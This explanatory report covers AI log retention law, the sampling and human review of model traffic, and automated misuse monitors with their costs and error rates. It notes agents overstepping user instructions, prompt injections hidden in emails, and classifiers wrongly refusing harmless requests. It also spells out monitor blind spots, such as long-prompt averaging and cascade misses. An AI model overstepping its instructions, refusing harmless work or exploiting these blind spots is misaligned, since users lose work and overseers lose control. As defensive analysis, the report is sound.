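The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

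The logging duties depend on how an organisation uses a system, so a powerful general-purpose model doesn't fall under them merely because it handles quadrillions of tokens. The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, but it presumes a model is in that group based on the computing power used to train it. Ansari compares such thresholds in the EU, the United States and Britain and finds that none imposes an obligation based on the computing a model does when people use it.

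### Data protection and deletion

European data-protection law, by contrast, limits the records organisations can keep. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows them to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form only for as long as that purpose requires. People can also ask organisations to delete their data. Prompts contain a lot of personal data, often about people who never used the system, such as a patient whose doctor asks for a summary of the case.

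The GDPR and the AI Act can be compatible. The GDPR's right to deletion has exceptions for data that an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or handle a legal claim, and the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data-protection law provides otherwise. But a company still has to explain why it needs each kind of record and for how long, so it can't use the AI Act to justify keeping every conversation indefinitely.

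For many European firms, who holds the records matters as much as how long they are kept. Retention by the AI company is awkward to approve under the GDPR and separate rules for health and financial records, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. If the customer stores the records instead, one fewer outside party holds the data, but the customer still has to justify keeping it.

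A company can also keep different parts of the record for different periods. It might delete the text of a conversation after 30 days but keep the time, the model version, the list of tool calls and a hash of the text for a year. Nobody can read the conversation from the hash, but if the customer later produces a copy, anyone with the hash can check whether it has been altered. The hash is useful only if someone still has a copy, and even the list of times and actions that the company keeps can be personal data.

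### The New York Times orders

A court order also overrides a retention policy. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had infringed its copyright by training models on its articles. The newspaper wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence that the chatbot reproduced its work, and worried that OpenAI was deleting relevant conversations at users' request.

On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted and chats that privacy laws might have required OpenAI to erase. The order applied to ChatGPT's consumer plans and to ordinary API use. It did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve.

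The general duty to preserve new logs ended on September 26, 2025, after the parties reached an agreement that the court approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside and to keep preserving logs from accounts that the news organisations had identified.

The parties then disputed how much of the existing record OpenAI had to hand over. The news organisations had first asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had offered a random sample of 20 million, drawn from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that appeared relevant, arguing that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. On November 7, 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the entire sample after removing identifying details. In December she rejected its request to reconsider, and District Judge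 Sidney Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026.

The sampled conversations all date from before the preservation order. OpenAI had them because it keeps a consumer's chats until the user deletes them, so the court could have ordered OpenAI to produce them even if it had never told the company to stop deleting chats.

The sample of 20 million conversations was less than 0.05% of those OpenAI had kept, which implies a total of more than 40 billion. At an average of 2,000 tokens each, the sample would take up 160 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop, and cost about $3 a month to store. Storing 40 billion conversations would take 320 terabytes and cost about $6,400 a month. The serious objections concerned privacy. People had typed medical, legal and family matters into ChatGPT without expecting a newspaper's lawyers to read them, and removing names doesn't always hide who wrote a detailed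 personal account.

The case gives companies a reason to keep less text, because a court can't order them to produce text that no longer exists. It also gives business customers a reason to ask who would receive such an order. If the text is stored in a bank's own cloud account, a litigant might have to pursue the bank instead of the AI company, or might argue that the AI company still has enough control over the records to produce them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had addressed that question when they announced their new systems, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*.

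## Human review, sampling and summaries

Adults read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, calculated this average from 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that most adults read between 175 and 300. A person who did nothing but read for eight hours a day, 21 days a month, would get through

238 × 60 × 8 × 21 ≈ 2.4 million words ≈ 3.2 million tokens

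a month. One quadrillion tokens a month would therefore need about 310 million full-time readers, which is close to the population of the United States.

| Text to read each month | Trillion tokens | Full-time readers |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed: Google, OpenAI's APIs and China's lower count | 8,000 | 2.5 billion |
| Estimated output within that total | 400 to 800 | 125 to 250 million |
| One quadrillion tokens processed | 1,000 | 310 million |
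| The same, from runs like the twenty-step agent, without repeats | 84 | 26 million |
| The same, from steps like *TraceLab*'s median, without repeats | 9 | 2.8 million |

Removing repeated text reduces the work far more than reading faster would. Brysbaert cites an older estimate of 650 words a minute for scanning a text for particular words without following the argument. Reading a quadrillion tokens at that speed would still take 115 million people. Reviewers also have to judge what they read, and much of an agent's transcript is code, so even 238 words a minute is probably too fast for review.

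### The people who review content

Social media companies employ the largest teams doing comparable work. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *What is content moderation?* (2024) estimates that moderators worldwide may number in the hundreds of thousands, including more than 40,000 people at TikTok. Meta (2022) counted over 15,000 reviewers at its partner firms. If there are 300,000 moderators and all of them switched to reading AI text, they could read about 1 trillion tokens a month, or 0.1% of a quadrillion.

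Moderators work fast because most posts are short. IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* quotes a moderator in Colombia who had to handle 700 to 1,000 cases a shift, at 7 to 12 seconds each. A person reads about 40 words in ten seconds. The average response in the Chutes records had 410 tokens and would take 78 seconds to read. The transcript of the twenty-step agent would take almost an hour and a half, so a reviewer could read five of that length in a day.

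At $20 an hour, reading a million tokens costs about $1,050 in wages. Anthropic charges $40 to generate the same amount with Fable 5.2, so paying a person to read the output would cost about 26 times as much as generating it.

These workforces are also shrinking. TikTok reported 3,738 moderators for the EU in August 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024, and automated systems made 94.1% of its removals in the first half of 2026 without human review, according to Social Media Today (2026). At Meta, language models have taken over half of the requests that used to go to human reviewers, according to a Financial Times report cited in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta's internal tests found that the models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations, though some employees complained that the models also blocked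 harmless posts.

AI companies use people mainly to check what software has already flagged. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report*, which covers its EU services in 2024, describes moderators who review images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, agents who confirm most of the violations that can lead to closing an account, and staff who handle appeals. Investigators also search for particular kinds of abuse, such as scams, and human raters periodically check the automated systems' decisions. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) also describes automated detection followed by human review of some of the flagged content.

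### Estimating rates from a random sample

Reviewers can estimate how common a behaviour is without reading most of the text. Suppose a fraction *p* of all responses is harmful, and reviewers read *n* responses chosen at random. The chance that they find no harmful ones is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. Reviewers who find no harmful responses can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

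If a sample of 3,000 responses contains no harmful ones, the rate of harmful responses is probably below one in a thousand. On a service that answers a billion requests a day, that could still mean up to a million harmful responses a day. To show that the number is probably below a thousand a day, reviewers would have to check 3 million responses and find no harmful ones. At the average length in the Chutes records, about 385 people could read that many in a month.

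The formula doesn't include the total volume of text. A random sample of 3,000 responses gives the same upper limit on the rate of harmful responses whether the company handles a billion tokens or a quadrillion, so growth in traffic doesn't make rates harder to measure. But at the same rate, ten times the traffic produces ten times as many harmful responses. A company that wants to check that the number of harmful responses stays below a fixed limit therefore has to enlarge its sample as its traffic grows.

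Measuring a rate takes more work than setting an upper limit on it. To estimate *p* to within a fraction *r* of its value, with 95% confidence, reviewers need

*n* = 1.96² × (1 − *p*) / (*p* × *r*²)

items. For a behaviour found in 0.05% of messages and a margin of one tenth, this is 3.84 × 0.9995 / (0.0005 × 0.01), or about 770,000 messages. About 384 of them would show the behaviour, and the precision depends almost entirely on that number. A behaviour found in 10% of messages needs a sample of only about 3,500.

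The formula assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. If they wrongly flag one harmless message in a thousand, a true rate of 0.05% will look like 0.15%, and a larger sample will only make the wrong figure more precise. A second reviewer can correct most of these errors by checking the roughly 1,150 messages flagged in the first round. Finding the cases that the first round missed is much harder, because they could be anywhere among the other 769,000 messages.

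### Why samples miss rare events

A sample can give an accurate rate and still miss almost every individual case. If reviewers read a random 1% of conversations, they have a 1% chance of seeing a particular conversation in which someone plans an attack. If there are *k* such conversations and each enters the sample independently, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.99^*k*, or 63% for 100 conversations.

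| Share of conversations reviewed | One event | 100 events | 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |

Reviewers would have to read 95% of all output to have a 95% chance of catching a single event. Sampling therefore works for faults that show up in thousands of conversations, but it can't be relied on to catch a catastrophe that a single conversation could cause. Even when a sample includes a harmful conversation, the reviewer usually reads it after the harm has happened.

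The table's figures also hold only if the events are independent. If one agent makes 100 dangerous tool calls in a single session and reviewers sample whole sessions, they see either all 100 calls or none, and their chance of catching any is back to 1%.

Sampling single messages loses the context. If a reviewer needs to see two particular messages together to recognise a plan, a 1% sample of messages has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of including both. Reviewers looking for gradual changes or coordinated attacks need samples of whole conversations, or of everything an account did over several weeks, and these take much longer to read.

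### Choosing where to look

Reviewers find more cases if they read the text most likely to contain them. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, measured how much this helps on Twitter. Three trained native speakers labeled each tweet in a sample of 540,000, drawn from all 375 million public tweets posted in 24 hours in September 2022. About 0.29% of tweets were hateful, or roughly 225,000 a day across the eight languages in the study.

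Software could not reliably separate hateful tweets from merely offensive ones, but it ranked them well. About half of the hateful tweets fell within the 3.2% that the software scored highest. Roughly one in 22 tweets in that group was hateful, compared with one in 345 overall, so a reviewer would find hateful tweets there about 16 times as often as by reading at random.

Tonneau and colleagues then simulated moderators who read the highest-scoring tweets first, with a score that also counted how much attention each tweet was getting. With the staff Twitter reported at the time, this would have prevented about a quarter of the engagement with hateful tweets. Preventing 80% of the engagement with English-language hateful tweets would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue, so they blamed the persistence of hate speech on how companies spend their money.

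Ranking content for human review may work less well for AI companies than for social media companies. Chatbot conversations are longer than tweets, and they are private, so there are no reactions from other users to show which ones matter. A request for help with a crime can also look like a student's question.

Ranking also biases what reviewers learn. In the Twitter data, the other half of the hateful tweets were among the 96.8% with lower scores, which a reviewer working from the top might never reach. If a model's most dangerous behaviour gets low scores, a team that reads only flagged conversations will keep finding the problems it already knew about. The share of harmful items in its queue is also a poor estimate of the share in all traffic.

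Statisticians correct for this by reading some of the unflagged text too and keeping track of each item's chance of selection. Suppose a company has a million conversations, and its software flags 10,000 of them:

| Group | Conversations | Reviewed | Harmful ones found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 10,000 | 5 | 495 |

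Each harmful conversation found in the first group counts as 10 in the estimate, and each one in the second group counts as 99. The estimated total is about 2,500 harmful conversations, or 0.25%. Dividing the 205 cases found by the 11,000 conversations reviewed would give 1.9%, which is more than seven times too high. A purely random sample of 11,000 would give a fair estimate of the rate but find only about 27 cases to learn from.

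Most of the uncertainty comes from the five cases found in the unflagged group. With so few cases, the true number in that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 160 to 1,160. Reading more flagged conversations would not narrow that range, so the company should put its extra effort into reading unflagged ones.

A few hundred customers process a large part of all tokens, so a random sample of tokens consists mostly of their traffic. A customer that processes a trillion tokens a year is 200 million times as likely to appear in it as a person who uses 5,000. Reviewers can give both the same chance by choosing accounts at random and reading one conversation from each. But the results then describe the typical account instead of the typical token, and someone who opens 1,000 accounts gets 1,000 times the weight of someone with one.

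A company can sample its agents' tool calls by kind of action. Suppose its agents make 10 million calls a day, of which 100,000 delete files, send money or change who has access to a system. Reviewers who can check 10,000 calls a day would see 0.1% of all calls if they sampled at random, but 10% of the risky ones if they looked at nothing else, which would make them 100 times as likely to catch a wrongful payment. They would miss an agent that only reads a confidential file and repeats its contents in an answer, or one that hides a deletion inside a script with a harmless name. Reviewers can also check a small random sample of the other calls to test whether the list of risky actions is right.

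### Clio's summaries of conversations

Sampling and ranking both require people to decide what counts as a problem before they start. In late 2024 Anthropic described a system called Clio that summarises large numbers of conversations so that staff can notice uses nobody had thought to look for. According to Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, it works in five steps:

1. **Extracting features.** A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details. Ordinary software records simple features, such as the number of turns.
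2. **Clustering.** Another program turns each short answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A method called k-means then sorts the lists into groups. It assigns each list to the nearest of *k* central points, moves each point to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
3. **Describing the clusters.** A model reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and a summary, again without private details.
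4. **Building a hierarchy.** Thousands of small clusters go into a few dozen broad categories, so an analyst can start at "writing assistance" and work down to help with a dark comedy.
5. **Exploring.** Analysts view the clusters on a map and can colour them by other features, such as how often the model refused.

To further protect privacy, Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and a model then removes any remaining summaries that reveal private information.

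Anthropic tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 conversations that a model had written to fit known topics. Clio placed 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good enough to describe a chatbot's main uses, but the 6% error rate is more than a hundred times the rate of a behaviour found in 0.05% of messages. Real conversations may also be harder to classify than the test ones.

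To test privacy, the company ran Clio on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final clusters. The relevant sample size is the number of clusters, which is much smaller. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries like Clio's, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size. With that minimum, 5,000 conversations could form at most 100 clusters. Finding no failures in 100 clusters shows only that the failure rate is probably below 3%, and is little evidence of whether the system would withstand a deliberate attempt to make it leak.

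Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. At that price, a billion conversations would cost about $490,000. Anthropic's main analysis covered one million conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans. Web and mobile app development was the largest category, with more than 10% of the total.

When Anthropic's safety staff use Clio, they turn off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised people can trace results to individual accounts. In one case, Clio found a large cluster of requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were coordinated and removed them. Other clusters led investigators to accounts reselling access to Claude.

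Clio also revealed mistakes in Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how worrying each conversation was, then compared each cluster's average rating with how often the classifiers had flagged its conversations. The two measures generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they differed, the classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. The classifiers had also missed many translations of sexually explicit text.

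The comparison treated the model's ratings as correct, so it would not reveal anything that both the model and the classifiers missed. Anthropic does not automatically close accounts based on Clio clusters, because a cluster can include people who did nothing wrong.

Clio cannot find a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. In a sample of one million conversations, a one-in-a-million request would appear about once. The clustering would probably put it in a larger group with a harmless title. If it did get its own cluster, the privacy rules, when switched on, would delete that cluster for being too small.

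### Classifying a million ChatGPT conversations

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used fixed categories instead of letting clusters emerge. The study covered about 1.1 million conversations, sampled uniformly from May 2024 to July 2025, according to Grounding Page's *How People Are Using ChatGPT*. A model first removed personal information. Five automated classifiers then labelled the messages, for example by topic, by what the user wanted, and by whether the message was about work.

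No researcher read the messages. According to United Nations University, the team also used a "data clean room", a secure system that ran only approved queries and returned results only for groups of at least 100 users.

Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together accounted for nearly 80% of conversations, while programming was a fairly small part. Sampling error hardly matters for findings like these. With 1.1 million conversations, the margin of error for a topic with a 10% share is about 0.06 percentage points. If the classifier wrongly puts 2% of other conversations under that topic, the share is off by 1.8 points, about thirty times the margin of error.

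The main question about the results is therefore how accurate the classifiers are, and the privacy rules make it harder to answer. Researchers who aren't allowed to read the sampled messages have to test the classifiers on other conversations, such as public collections, where users and topics may differ. An error that affects only private conversations could go unnoticed.

The minimum group size, which is designed to protect individuals, also limits what such a system can reveal about rare behaviour. If each conversation in the sample came from a different user, a category would need to make up about one in 11,000 conversations to include 100 people. ChatGPT was handling more than 2.5 billion messages a day, and at that rate the threshold can hide something that happens about 230,000 times a day.

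### Signs of suicidal planning in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is over a million people a week (Dataconomy, 2025).

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People a week, of 800 million | Share of messages |
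|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Even if both used the same definition, the share of users would normally be higher, because one such message is enough to count a user who sent many others on different subjects.

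OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improve, because small differences in measurement have a large effect on rates this low. If the software wrongly flagged one in every thousand users who showed no signs of suicidal planning, those errors would account for 0.1 percentage points of the 0.15%, or about 800,000 people. Missed cases would make the estimate too low. OpenAI didn't say how many conversations it had examined or how often its software was wrong, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error for the estimate of a million people.

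Clinicians do not always agree about these conversations either. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 of its models' responses to serious mental health situations, and they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was acceptable. On 630 responses to conversations about suicide and self-harm, they found 52% fewer unacceptable answers from the new GPT-5 model than from the older GPT-4o. These conversations were deliberately hard, so the result can be used to compare the two models but doesn't show how often ChatGPT answered badly in ordinary use.

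A sample would be enough to track the rate from month to month. If OpenAI examined a random 1% of its weekly users, it would find about 12,000 people with signs of suicidal planning. Its estimate would be within about 2% of the true rate if the labels were correct, but the other 1,188,000 people with these signs would remain unidentified.

Once software has found the conversations, people could plausibly review them. Spending ten minutes on each of 1.2 million users would take 200,000 hours a week, or about 5,000 full-time staff, a third of the number of reviewers Meta's partners employed. Many users would object to a stranger reading those conversations, and a review days later may come too late to help. To find these users, software has to read every conversation, including those of the 99.85% who showed no such signs.

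## Automated monitoring: cost and false alarms

A monitor is an AI model or smaller program that reads another model's traffic and scores how likely that traffic is to be harmful. Monitors can read every request, which people can't. A cheap one adds about 3% to the cost of a request, and that share doesn't rise as traffic grows. False alarms are a harder problem than cost. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, a monitor that wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand raises more than a hundred false alarms for every real case it finds.

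### What monitors read and when they act

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define a monitor by which part of the conversation it reads, how often it checks, and how it calculates a suspicion score. The operator sets a threshold, and the monitor flags anything that scores at or above it. A lower threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones.

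The simplest monitors are small classifiers that read text. Developers train a language model, much smaller than the one it will guard, on labelled examples until it gives reliable scores. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described an early Anthropic system with two of these classifiers. One read the user's prompt. The other read the answer as the main model generated it, and after each token estimated the probability that the full answer would be harmful. If the estimate crossed the threshold, the system cut the answer off. During testing, a software error delayed the cutoff, so users could receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

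An answer can look harmless until it is read with the prompt, for example if both use a code word for a chemical. Anthropic therefore replaced its separate prompt and answer classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the two together.

A probe reads the main model's internal calculations instead of the text. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results:

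score for a token = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

Here the *x* values are the activations, the *w* values are the weights, and *b* is a constant. The main model has to calculate the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each. A probe on all the layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

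The probe also has to combine the token scores into a single score for the prompt. Averaging them works badly for long prompts, because one harmful request barely changes the average over 900,000 tokens of code. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that a probe that averaged its scores missed 99% of attacks placed in long prompts, as reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The probe they selected for further tests missed 3%. It takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest. A version that relied on the highest-scoring single tokens missed none but wrongly flagged 44% of harmless long prompts, because a longer prompt has more chances of producing a stray high score.

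A full language model can also act as a monitor. It receives a transcript and written instructions, and it can reason about them before giving a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes one such model, which takes a safety policy and a piece of content as inputs. The operator can change the rules by editing the policy, whereas an ordinary classifier has to be retrained. OpenAI notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate.

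| Kind of monitor | What it reads | When it usually acts |
|---|---|---|
| Small text classifier | The prompt, the answer or both | Before the answer, or token by token during it |
| Activation probe | The main model's internal numbers | While the main model reads and writes |
| Full language model | A transcript and a written policy | Before an agent's action, or after a message |

Giving a monitor more text doesn't always improve it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language-model monitor that checks a coding agent's riskier actions before they run. The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they might persuade the monitor to approve something dangerous. Anthropic also removes the results of earlier actions, because a file or web page the agent read could contain malicious instructions.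 Putting both back made the monitor worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. But without the earlier results, the monitor can't tell whether an agent that cancels "job abc123" looked up that name or made it up.

Pramod and colleagues also found that monitors should judge an agent's actions. They measured how often a monitor rated a random harmful transcript higher than a random harmless one, which is called AUC or AUROC. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. When an email or web page contained hidden instructions for the agent, monitors that judged the agent's actions had an AUC of 0.99, while those that judged the content of the conversation had an AUC of 0.52.

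A correct flag can come too late. The benchmark measures whether the first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. In half of the hidden-instruction attacks, this window was no more than two messages, so a monitor that checked every tenth message would usually miss it. When a user spread a harmful task over several requests, the median window was ten messages. OpenAI sometimes lets its reasoning monitor run alongside the conversation so that users don't have to wait. That is reasonable for text the company can still withdraw, but it can't take back a sent email or a leaked password.

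### The cost of checking a request

The relative cost of a monitor is its own bill divided by the bill for the original request:

added cost = (tokens read × input price + tokens written × output price) / cost of the original request

The prices in the top line are for the monitor. A request with 6,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens is close to the average in the Chutes records. Google charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Gemini 4 Neon, as NDTV Profit reports, so this request costs $0.018 + $0.006 = $0.024. The monitor has to read all 6,400 tokens.

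| Monitor | Cost of the check | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier at $0.10 per million tokens, score only | $0.00064 | 3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, 100-token verdict | $0.00051 | 2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, 1,000 tokens of reasoning | $0.00078 | 3% |
| The same model as the one it checks, 100-token verdict | $0.0207 | 86% |
| The same model, 1,000 tokens of reasoning | $0.0342 | 143% |

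The assumed $0.10 price is realistic. OpenRouter lists gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two safety models, at $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens. A company that runs its own monitors pays its own computing costs instead of list prices, which changes the dollar amounts but probably not the rough proportions.

The formula doesn't include the number of requests because monitoring costs and revenue both grow in proportion to traffic. Reading a quadrillion tokens at $0.10 per million would cost $100 million, about 1,250 times as much as storing them for a month. But customers would pay $3.75 billion for those tokens at the example's prices, so monitoring would still cost about 3% of revenue.

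Monitoring's relative cost can rise when traffic shifts to agents, because agents mostly re-read cached input, which providers charge much less for. In *TraceLab*, the median coding step re-reads about 119,000 tokens and adds 1,089 new ones. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, that step costs about 3.9 cents if all the re-read tokens come from the cache. A monitor priced at $0.10 per million input tokens that re-reads the whole history at every step without a cache adds 1.2 cents, or 31%, and the percentage rises as the history grows. If the monitor keeps notes and reads only the new tokens, it adds 0.3%.

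### Cheap checks before expensive ones

A company can avoid most of the cost of a good monitor by using a cascade, in which a cheap check reads everything and passes only suspicious items to a more expensive one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, calculate the cost as

total cost = cost of the cheap check + *f* × cost of the expensive check

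where *f* is the share of harmless items that the cheap check passes on. The formula leaves out harmful items because there are too few of them to affect the bill. If the $0.10 classifier passes 5% of requests to a monitor as large as the main model, the total is 2.7% + 0.05 × 86%, or 7% of the original cost. With a probe as the cheap check, it is just over 4%.

The cost of a monitoring cascade hardly changes when misbehaviour becomes more common. *StepShield* (2026) tested one on the steps of AI agents. A static check handled 74.2% of steps and passed the other 25.8% to a language model, which saved about 74% of the cost of sending every step to the language model. When the share of rogue behaviour rose from 1% to 20%, the share of escalated steps rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%, because most escalated steps were complicated rather than rogue.

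Even a fairly cheap first check can take up most of the monitoring budget, because it reads everything. In one Anthropic cascade, the first classifier cost about a third as much per item as the second, but the second read only about 10% of the traffic, so the first accounted for 77% of the total cost. Replacing the first classifier with a probe removes nearly all of its cost.

OpenAI first uses small classifiers to find conversations on subjects such as biology or self-harm, then has a reasoning model review them. OpenAI reported in 2025 that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing in some recent launches. The company often applies strict policies and heavy checking when it releases a model, then adjusts them once it knows more about the risks.

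The main weakness of a cascade is that text passed by the first check never reaches the second, more compute-intensive one. Operators therefore set the first check's threshold low and accept many false positives, which only trigger the second check. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that attackers may find the weaker first model easier to fool, and their tests didn't include people trying to do that.

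Misses also add up, as Anthropic found with the monitor for its coding agent. The monitor first runs a quick check that gives a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. If this check flags an action, a slower check reasons about the same text, most of which it can read from the cache.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

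The slower check can only release actions that the quick check has flagged. It cleared most of the false alarms but also let through some dangerous actions. The miss rates come from only 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, so the 17% miss rate represents about nine missed actions, and the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The false alarm rate is more certain because it comes from 10,000 real tool calls.

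### Measured overheads and error rates

Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 that their classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The rise in refusals, about 19 in 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers*.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared four versions a year later. In the cost column, 100 is the cost of the older design, which has separate classifiers for prompts and answers.

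| System | Relative computing cost | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last system ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the final check flagged 0.05%, so the final check cleared more than 99% of the escalated exchanges. For escalated exchanges, the system combined both monitors' scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4. This fits the earlier result, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%.

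The improvement in false alarms is less clear. Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% of requests as an 87% drop, but the older design refused only 0.073% in the newer comparison. From that figure, the drop is about a third, and two of the more expensive designs refused fewer requests. The 0.05% also includes correct refusals, so the rate of wrong refusals must be somewhat lower.

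These classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company that also wants to detect fraud, hacking or self-harm needs additional or broader monitors, and each subject adds its own false alarms.

Google's probes are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which can closely resemble requests for help with ordinary security work. Kramár and colleagues compared the probes with Gemini 2.5 models that received the same prompts and a written instruction to classify them.

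| Monitor | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 13.4% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Probe that averages all tokens | 1.05% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% |

The selected probe performed about as well as the language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using either monitor alone, and another setting outperformed Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the ranking of the monitors is much less certain than the cost savings.

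These error rates also depend on how the researchers set the thresholds, which was to count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Giving false alarms less weight would catch more attacks but wrongly flag more ordinary users.

### Why most alarms are false

A false positive rate of 0.1% sounds low, but whether it is low enough depends on how rare the harmful items are. If a share *p* of all items is harmful, and the monitor detects a share *d* of those and wrongly flags a share *q* of the harmless ones, then the share of flagged items that are real cases is

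precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

Take ChatGPT's 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025. Suppose that one prompt in 100,000 is harmful, and that a monitor detects 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. These three rates are assumptions. In one day:

- 25,000 prompts are harmful, and the monitor flags 22,500 of them.
- Almost 2.5 billion prompts are harmless, and the monitor flags about 2.5 million of them.
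- Precision is 22,500 / 2,522,500, or 0.9%.

On average, one in every 112 flagged prompts would be a real case. At five minutes per prompt, checking all the flagged prompts would take about 26,300 people working eight-hour shifts every day.

Judging a monitor only by its detection and false positive rates, without considering how rare harmful cases are, is an example of the base-rate fallacy. Precision reaches about half only when the false positive rate *q* is as small as *pd*. To reach that in this example, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than about one in 110,000 harmless prompts.

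Neither precision nor relative cost depends on the total volume. Ten times as many prompts would produce ten times as many flags, and 0.9% of them would still be correct.

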